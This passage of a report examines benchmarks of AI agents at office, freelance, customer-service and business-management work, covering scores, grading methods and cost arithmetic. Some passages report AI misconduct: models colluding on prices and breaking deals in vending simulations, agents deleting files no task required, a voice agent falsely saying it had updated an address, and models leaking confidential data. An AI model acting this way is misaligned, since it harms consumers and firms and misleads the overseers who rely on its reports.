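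Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. GPT-5 reached about 39% and GPT-4o, released more than a year earlier, 12.5%. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text and made fewer mistakes in following instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to convert each page to an image and inspect it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. That is more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude, so win-or-tie rates depend on prompting as well as on a model's capability.

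Professional grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses, and agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts. The automated grader's agreement with professionals averaged 66%, compared with 71% between two professionals. Two graders who flipped coins between winning and losing would agree half the time, so both figures are less impressive than they sound. The automated grader also agreed with professionals less often on OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favor their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend professional graders for anything important.

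### What GDPval implies about time and cost

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals and at about 1/474 of the cost. These ratios leave out checking the result and redoing it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated the average time for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result falls short:

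T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The total time with AI is T = M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the professional's time without AI. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109, and the 90-fold ratio of H to M implies that M was about 4.5 minutes. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional works 1.12 times as fast as without AI, and the same calculation with wages makes the task 1.18 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, the professional would be slower than without AI.

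The result depends mostly on review time. In this formula, a model saves time only if its win rate exceeds about 28%, the share of H that the model's work and the review take. A model that won every time would make the professional 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each product.

The formula understates the model's advantage in some ways, since a professional could repair a weak draft without starting again, and a supervisor would often review a human's work too. But it favors the model by assuming that the reviewer always recognizes a bad result. The estimate also depends heavily on H, which the professionals reported themselves. If they overstated their times by a quarter, GPT-5's speed advantage would shrink from 12% to about 4%.

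Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs its own version of the test, called GDPval-AA. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1,932 points. The points rank models against each other, so unlike a win-or-tie rate, they don't show how often a model's work would match a professional's.

### APEX-Agents

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the request. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the expert-contractor marketplace Mercor, tests whether agents can find the material themselves. Teams of experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner and associate, and spent five to ten days working on an invented project for a colleague who played the client. They sent emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slide decks. The agents then worked in an environment made up of the teams' files, which averaged 166 per project.

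There are 33 of these environments, with 480 tasks divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent has mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and other office programs, but no web search. In one task, the agent has to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts in a separate file. Most tasks need only a short written reply, but 58 require the agent to create or edit a file.

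APEX-Agents grades work against a checklist instead of by blind comparison. Experts wrote one to ten true-or-false criteria for each task, such as whether the reply gives the correct figure, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, applies the criteria. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 test judgments, far more often than GDPval's automated grader did. Checking whether a reply contains a certain number is easier than deciding which of two reports is better.

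Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest overall score, 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. The best scores by profession were 27.3% in banking, 22.7% in consulting and 25.9% in law. All eight models date from 2025, so these figures are a baseline for newer systems.

Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each task, which also measures reliability. GPT-5.2 passed 11% of the tasks every time and 40% at least once. It therefore passed 29% of the tasks on some runs but not others, so one success is not enough reason for an employer to rely on it.

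The way Mercor made the tasks probably lowered the scores. The experts who wrote them could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did on a draft, then make it harder for those models. A random sample of work from the same professions would probably have been easier.

Vidgen and colleagues also checked their estimates of how long the tasks take, which most such tests do not do. Experts who had not written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, and needed 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours. If GDPval's professionals had also overestimated by about a quarter, the result would be the weaker 4% gain.

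### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and paid them for work they had already sold, at an average of $41 per project. A few dozen more projects came from other sources, including work the team found online. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, game development, video, audio and data analysis. Each has the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

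The researchers left out physical work, projects that require talking with a client or a team, and results that take time to judge, such as better search rankings. They also excluded work that graders could not open in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming.

The graders act as a reasonable client. They know which product is the professional's and decide whether the AI's product satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and would be accepted. Three graders vote on each project, spending 11 minutes on average, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of accepted projects the automation rate, which is equivalent to a win-or-tie rate. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this shows little when nearly every AI product fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

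Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Clients had paid $143,991 for all the projects, including $1,720 for the ones on which Manus succeeded. About 46% of all the agents' products were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

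The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, almost twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

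Some of the early growth came from better equipment. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three-quarters of the median price that clients had paid freelancers. It may have spent much less on most projects, but if it used the full budget, AI would not always be much cheaper than a freelancer.

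Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them. This also makes the test hard for outsiders to assess. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, marks it "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### Why the scores were so far apart

Researchers ran GPT-5 on all three tests, so the comparison need not mix different models.

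| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and law tasks | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Human time | Median 5 hours | Mean 1.8 hours (experts' estimate) | Median 11.5 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Short written reply | Designs, 3D models, video, audio, web applications |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | Meets every criterion | As good as a professional's work and acceptable to a client |
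| Judge | Professionals, without labels | Language model | People who know which work is the professional's |
| Best score at publication | 47.6% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

Task length explains little of the gap, even though the freelance projects take more than twice as long as GDPval's tasks and models did best on GDPval's shortest tasks. Going from five hours to 11.5 is 1.2 doublings, which at METR's software slope of 0.6 would lower GPT-5's 39% to about 24%, still far above 1.7%. Length also doesn't predict success within the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by human time, newer models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The organization concluded that a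 time horizon doesn't fit the index, as was true of the MIT data.

Different standards of acceptance don't explain the gap either, and they may hide part of it. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's, and they rated 29% of it bad or worse. The rest was either acceptable but weaker than the professional's work or, in the second group's view, better. If graders had asked only whether the work was usable, as a client might, GPT-5's GDPval score would have been about 82%.

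Disagreement among GDPval's graders raises low scores somewhat. If graders made errors independently, 71% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was always worse would still win that often. The error rate on weak work must be lower, since GPT-4o scored only 12.5%. The index's three-way vote removes much of this error.

The instructions for the two tests do not differ enough either. GDPval's graders considered 89% of requests well specified, and Mazeika and colleagues got the brief and input files from the freelancer who had done the job, to make sure nothing essential was missing. But some briefs leave much to the maker's judgment. For one 60-second animated advertisement, the only input file was a recording of the voiceover.

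GPT-5 scored half as much on APEX-Agents as on GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks were shorter and usually needed only a written reply. Missing information matters in this comparison because agents had to search a project's files for the facts. They also failed a task if they missed a single criterion. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find the data. This was mostly because it struggled to work out the context.

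Most of the gap between GDPval and the index therefore comes from the kind of work and the kind of file. GDPval draws on office jobs, which usually produce documents that a model can write as text or code. The freelance projects include many designs for buildings and rings, as well as animations and games, for which an agent has to operate specialist programs and then look at or listen to the result. In 2025 the agents were bad at this. GPT-5 scored higher on the index when it could only type commands (1.7%) than when it could also see the screen and use a mouse (0.8%), though the difference is about two projects. The agents' successes on the index were largely reports, charts and simple images, which are more like GDPval's work.

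GDPval's results also depend on which work it includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law. Choosing fields this way is good for tracking the most advanced models, though Kan and colleagues have an interest in recommending it. GDPval's broader sample is more useful for estimating how much of an economy's work AI could do, because a test limited to the fields where AI matters most would exaggerate the total.

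### What a win-or-tie rate leaves out

A win-or-tie rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one equally if both lose. Patwardhan and colleagues' second group of experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so roughly one product in 55 was catastrophic. By GDPval's estimates, a firm that used the work unchecked would save about $360 on each task, or nearly $20,000 in total for every catastrophic product. If each catastrophic product cost the firm more than that on average, it would lose money, even without counting the much larger share of work that was merely bad.

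Agents that work inside a company's files can also do damage that a grader of the final product doesn't see. In 36 of the 30,720 runs on APEX-Agents, an agent deleted files, though no task required it. GPT-5.2 deleted the most.

The cost of checking work is harder to reduce than the cost of producing it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until its average pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%. For newer models, its pass rates were far too high: 17.9% for GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% for Opus 4.8's, when human graders had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

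In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. To find the fault, the reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right program and examine it, which takes some of the same skills as making it. As AI work looks better, busy managers are more likely to miss such errors.

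Much professional work never becomes a file that a grader could judge. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on private information, a company's own software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. The freelance index leaves out tutoring and project management for similar reasons. Before designing APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers. The respondents spent 47% of their time on core job activities, and the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An AI that matched them on every report would still leave more than half of their working week unchanged, unless the reports were the reason for many of the meetings.

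Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, in which the models have to gather some of the context themselves. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the next month, found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee. By contrast, Fable 5.2 had just matched professionals on two-fifths of the freelance projects, for which someone had already written the brief and gathered the files. But Epoch's 11 tasks are a small sample from one research group, and the graders were judging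 models that might replace them.

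## Testing AI agents in customer service

Some firms already let AI answer customers directly. The time horizon is a poor guide to how well this works, because a support contact usually takes a person only minutes. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-minute call from a customer who wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 3.6 hours, and at a slope of 0.6 METR's formula gives it a 98% chance of completing a three-minute software task. Yet GPT-5 completed 85% of the customer service tasks in *τ-Voice* by text chat, and the best of three voice agents completed only 38% under realistic phone conditions.

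Short customer service conversations can be hard for an AI agent because it has to get the facts from a customer, who may give them late or get them wrong. Company rules often forbid what the customer wants, and some mistakes, such as canceling the wrong flight, are difficult to undo.

### How a simulated-customer test works

The best-known tests come from Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024; τ is tau, for tool-agent-user) introduced the method, in which a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the store allows only the return or the exchange, Davis will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction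 also describes Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief".

The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records in the store's database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to find the order, work out both savings, explain the choice and carry out Davis's decision.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. In this case, the agent passes if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else and mentioned both $54.04 and $41.64. Scoring is consistent and takes little work because nobody has to judge the conversation. But the program can miss policy breaches during the conversation. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the store's rules and still pass.

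The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In June 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, its retail score fell by only four points, so it had probably been relying mostly on common sense. Its airline score fell from 33% to 11%, because airline rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess. In a little over half of 36 sampled retail failures, the agent got details wrong, such as choosing the wrong lamp from the inventory. In a quarter of the 36, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in most of the others it left part of the request undone.

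### Succeeding every time

A support agent faces the same problem repeatedly, so Yao and colleagues also measured reliability. Their score, pass^k, is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged across tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 80%, which sounds like a demanding threshold for a time horizon, that chance is only 17%.

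To estimate the score from a limited number of runs, the test uses this formula for each task:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so its pass^4 on that task is 33%.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. A model with the same 61% chance of success on every task would score about 2%. GPT-4o scored much higher because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, which it completed nearly every time.

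An average success rate of 90% can therefore go with a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%. The low figure applies if the agent has a 90% chance of completing each task, and the high one if it always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. If an agent always fails on, say, refunds for group bookings, a firm could send those customers to its staff. An agent that fails one contact in ten at random would be harder to manage, because staff would have to check every contact.

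An agent can be consistent without being accurate. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard measures how often an agent's repeated runs end the same way. An agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50 for consistency, while one with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

### Harder tests and current scores

In many support contacts, the customer has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose simulated customers each have a mock phone with settings they can check and change. The agent has to talk them through turning off airplane mode or restarting the phone. Some customers are easy to help, while others are modeled on a nervous retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling.

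GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% in retail. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the customer's phone itself, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These gains measure how much worse the models did when they had to guide the customer. Success also fell as tasks required more actions, and was close to zero for tasks requiring more than seven. The number of actions therefore predicted difficulty in a way that the length of the call would not.

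Agents also have to find the rules they are meant to follow. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single policy document with 698 documents from an invented bank. Its 97 tasks each require, on average, about 19 documents and ten tool calls, and the agent can learn that some tools exist only by reading the documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. In another, the customer falsely says that the bank has approved a set of disputes, and many agents paid out without checking.

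The best model at launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the banking tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave each model the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so finding information was only part of the problem. Scores have risen quickly since, as they have on the older tests. The table combines results from the papers with later figures from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

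| Test | Best score at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61% (June 2024) | Leading models routinely above 80% |
| Airline | 35% (June 2024) | Leading models routinely above 80% |
| Telecom | about 50% (June 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Banking | 25.5% (March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

Reliability on the banking test has improved too. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 completed 20.6% of tasks on four attempts in a row, up from 9.3% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% on a single attempt.

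Some of the gain on the older tests comes from repairs to the tests. Barres and colleagues had people read the conversations and found that the simulated customer made a mistake that ruled out success in 12% of retail and 13% of airline conversations. The newer banking test had such errors in only four of 194 conversations. Princeton HAL's airline scores leave out 24 of the 50 original tasks because of faults such as answer keys that contradict the airline's policy. Sierra has since added corrections from outside users.

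Simulated customers are probably easier to deal with than real ones. Those in *τ-Voice* have perfect memory and more patience than most callers, and Shi and colleagues note that their simulated customers don't use the slang or muddled grammar of real ones.

### On the phone

Ray and colleagues gave voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI 278 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom tests. With clear American speech and no interruptions, the agents completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. Background noise, varied accents, coughs and interruptions reduced this to between 26% and 38%.

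The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them out letter by letter, and could not open the account without them. One agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had not. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 percentage points and Google's by only one, so an agent that does well on average may serve some customers badly. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the results may not hold for real speakers. The agents date from December 2025 to February 2026.

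### Business customers and confidential information

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work in customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep records of clients, sales and complaints. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells such software. They filled two Salesforce accounts with invented records, one for a company selling to other businesses and one for a company selling to consumers. The 19 kinds of task include routing a complaint to the right department, drawing conclusions from sales calls and spotting invalid products on a price quote.

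Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It completed 54% of the business tasks when the request contained all the necessary information, but only 35% when a simulated customer revealed that information over several messages. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of its failures and found that in nine of them, the agent had not asked for all the information it needed.

The researchers also sent requests that an agent should refuse, such as asking for another customer's phone number or the company's unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of them. Explicit instructions to protect confidential information raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals to 24%, while its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. A test that only compares database records would not detect these failures, because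 giving away a phone number leaves the records unchanged.

### What counts as a resolved contact

Live deployments are harder to assess because no answer key exists. Firms and their suppliers usually report either a resolution rate, which is the share of contacts settled without a transfer to a person, or the share that the AI "handled". But a contact can also end without a transfer because the customer gave up or decided to call again the next day. Hiding the option to speak to a person would raise the resolution rate without improving the AI.

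The definition of a successful resolution affects what firms pay. Sierra charges roughly $0.99 to $1.50 for each one, according to Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*, so a looser definition would bring it more money. If an AI closes 60 of 100 contacts at $0.99 each and staff handle the rest at $5 each, the firm seems to pay $259 instead of the previous $500, a saving of 48%. If 15 of those 60 customers come back and need help from staff, the bill rises to $334, the saving falls to 33%, and the real resolution rate is 45%. Even the 33% may overstate the saving if the contacts left for staff are harder and take longer than the old average.

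Resolution rates also depend heavily on what customers ask. Ingka Group, the largest operator of IKEA stores, launched a chatbot called Billie in 2021, before the current generation of language models. By 2023 Billie was handling about 47% of inquiries, or 3.2 million conversations, and had saved nearly €13 million, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026). That is about €4 per conversation. If a chatbot of that period could handle almost half of the inquiries, many were probably simple product questions, and a similar rate from a newer system would be weak evidence of its ability.

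### Firms that cut staff and hired again

The best-documented reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced an assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million contacts in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time employees. At that rate, each employee would handle about 3,300 contacts a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Either the contacts were very simple, or staff usually dealt with several chats at once, or the comparison overstated the assistant's work.

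Klarna stopped hiring support staff for more than a year. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report based on the interview, adds that Klarna resumed hiring with a pilot of two remote agents.

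Klarna kept AI for routine questions, and even as it resumed hiring it expected its workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, mostly because the company would not replace people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna employed about 7,000 people in 2022, two years before the assistant appeared, so AI customer service can't explain the whole decline. The case is good evidence that quality suffered when AI took over too much of the work, but only weak evidence that AI saved little labor.

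In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer support because a bot would answer calls and handle standard questions. Staff and their union said that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and offered the workers their jobs back, Vedomosti reports. Ingka instead retrained about 8,500 call center workers to advise customers on furnishing their homes. Remote sales of this kind brought in €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, though some of those customers would probably have bought in a store anyway.

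Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but they cover all kinds of jobs and come from companies with something to sell. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that the staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it. Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources leaders involved in AI-related layoffs. More than a third said they had brought back over half of the roles they had cut, according to IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*. Neither survey measures how many customer service jobs firms cut and never restored.

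### What a sound measure would combine

A firm deciding whether an AI agent works would need at least five measures: how many contacts it settles without the customer coming back, how often it breaks policy, how often it transfers customers to people, how satisfied customers are, and the cost per settled contact. Each is easy to improve by making another worse. An agent that grants every refund will please customers but break policy, and one that transfers every difficult customer will rarely make a mistake but will send more customers to staff.

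Simulated tests can't measure repeat contacts, because the simulated customer exists for only one conversation. They can check whether the agent did what it should have done, which firms seldom know about their real contacts. Huang and colleagues report one kind of policy breach, the failure to protect confidential information. *SupportAgentBench* (2026), a small test from Adelante, another seller of support software, reports needless transfers, forbidden actions and cost separately, with no overall score. It has only 162 conversations, 18 of which are designed to trick the agent into a forbidden action, so Adelante treats differences of one or two such actions between models as noise.

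Measuring customer satisfaction requires real people. *τ-Voice* does not measure it, but in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), people played the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and rated the agent afterward. Economists have more detailed data from a call center, including customer satisfaction and requests for a manager, but the agents there were people working with an AI assistant.

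Published costs usually cover only computing. In 2024 Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per retail task to run GPT-4o as the agent, or about $0.62 for each task it completed correctly. A firm would also have to pay someone to find and fix the 39% of tasks the agent failed.

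## Testing AI in management and strategy

Klarna could check any one answer from its AI assistant in minutes, but it took more than a year to judge its decision to rely on the assistant. Even then, nobody could know how the company would have done if it had kept hiring support staff. Most strategic decisions are hard to judge for the same reasons. A company that enters a new market may wait years to learn whether the move succeeded, and by then the economy, its competitors and its own staff will all have affected the result. Experts may still disagree about whether a profitable year came from the strategy or from a rise in demand that helped every firm in the industry.

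METR's software tasks have almost none of these difficulties. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are checkable, never involve other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace office workers. That is too strong for programming, where success rates on real work have risen along with time horizons, but it is fair for management.

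Tests of written management tasks judge an AI's answers without anyone carrying out the advice, so they don't measure its consequences. In the MIT study, workers rated 56% of AI answers to such tasks usable. APEX-Agents checks consulting work against a list of criteria.

### How many firms a fair test would need

In principle, researchers could give an AI adviser to randomly chosen firms and compare their profits with those of other firms. But profits differ so much for other reasons that the experiment would have to be very large. The usual formula for the number of firms in each group is:

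n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the adviser's effect, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between firms). The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,600 firms per group.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations can matter a great deal to an owner. If small firms earn an average profit of $500,000 a year with a standard deviation of $400,000, the effect is worth $40,000 a year, or 8% of profits. But an experiment with 100 firms in each group could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or $160,000 a year. If profits before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for earlier profits cuts the number of firms needed to detect the smaller effect by a quarter, to about 1,200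 per group. The same calculation applies to experiments that give AI to entrepreneurs.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations let researchers get results without waiting years and rerun the same market under a different manager. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one of the first. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. They kept each step simple so the test would measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly over a long period.

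The agents' performance often got worse as a run went on. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, a model mistook the continuing $2 daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end balance over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and the best models earn a small fraction of that. This comparison with humans is weaker than METR's, because METR timed people doing its tasks, while the $63,000 is an estimate.

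In a competitive version of the vending simulation, three models ran rival machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models soon began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

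Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs of a simulated shop and still underperformed, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. The same model ranked first on GDPval-AA in June 2026, so its skill at producing reports did not carry over to running the shop. Price fixing among competitors is illegal in the United States and can lead to prison, but a score that counts only money rewards it.

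In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) criticized the vending tests for their narrow range of decisions and stable conditions. Language models also played the suppliers in those tests and could reward promises that no real supplier would believe. *CEO-Bench* instead uses equations to determine almost everything that happens. The agent runs NovaMind, an invented software company, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has a database of 19 tables to analyze and 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients.

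Each simulated customer requires a minimum quality at any given price, and subscribes if the product exceeds it. The agent has to infer this hidden minimum and customers' satisfaction from cancellations, support requests and social media posts. Research takes days or weeks to improve the product, and mistakes show up later as lost customers and a worse reputation. Competitors copy broad improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group of customers.

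Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than their starting money, and not consistently across three runs. Most of the others went bankrupt before day 500. A fixed-rule program with no language model did better than every model. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early, then became passive once it had built up cash, and lost every customer partway through. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. Because the score counts only cash on the last day, a company with savings and no customers can score higher than one that is growing.

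*CEO Arena* (2026) put eight models in charge of rival companies in the same market, also for 500 days. Each company's score is its final cash plus the value of its unsold stock, minus its starting value. The researchers ran one market with all eight models, then eight more in which a rule-based program, the Rule CEO, replaced each model in turn. They repeated all nine runs with three random seeds. Real companies can't compare the same market with and without a particular manager in this way. The Rule CEO finished behind three models and ahead of five, with an average loss of $47,300 and no bankruptcies.

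A rule-based program can be a demanding or an easy comparison. If its writers knew the equations that drive the simulation, it resembles an answer key more than an ordinary manager, so the human baseline in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) is useful. In that paper, 11 models managed the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers over 132 simulated months, long enough to include booms and recessions.

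Simulations can also be too noisy to rank models. With n runs per model, the smallest difference between two models that a simulation can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, measured across runs of the same model. This comes from rearranging the formula for the number of firms.

| Test | Simulated period | Runs per model | Smallest detectable difference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
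| *Vending-Bench 2* | 1 year | 5 | 1.8 standard deviations | Estimated human strategy |
| *CEO-Bench* | 500 days | 3 | 2.3 standard deviations | Rule-based program |
| *CEO Arena* | 500 days | 24 | 0.8 standard deviations | Rule-based program |
| *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* | 11 years | 5 | 1.8 standard deviations | Human baseline |

The formula is optimistic for so few runs, so the true limits are higher. Small gaps between neighboring models on these leaderboards mean little.

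*AutoVend* (2026) lists several other tests, including simulated online stores and a supermarket, and notes that most score the accumulated economic outcome. Those scores probably have the same weakness as the vending score, which can't distinguish a good manager from one who cheats.

### Shops run by AI

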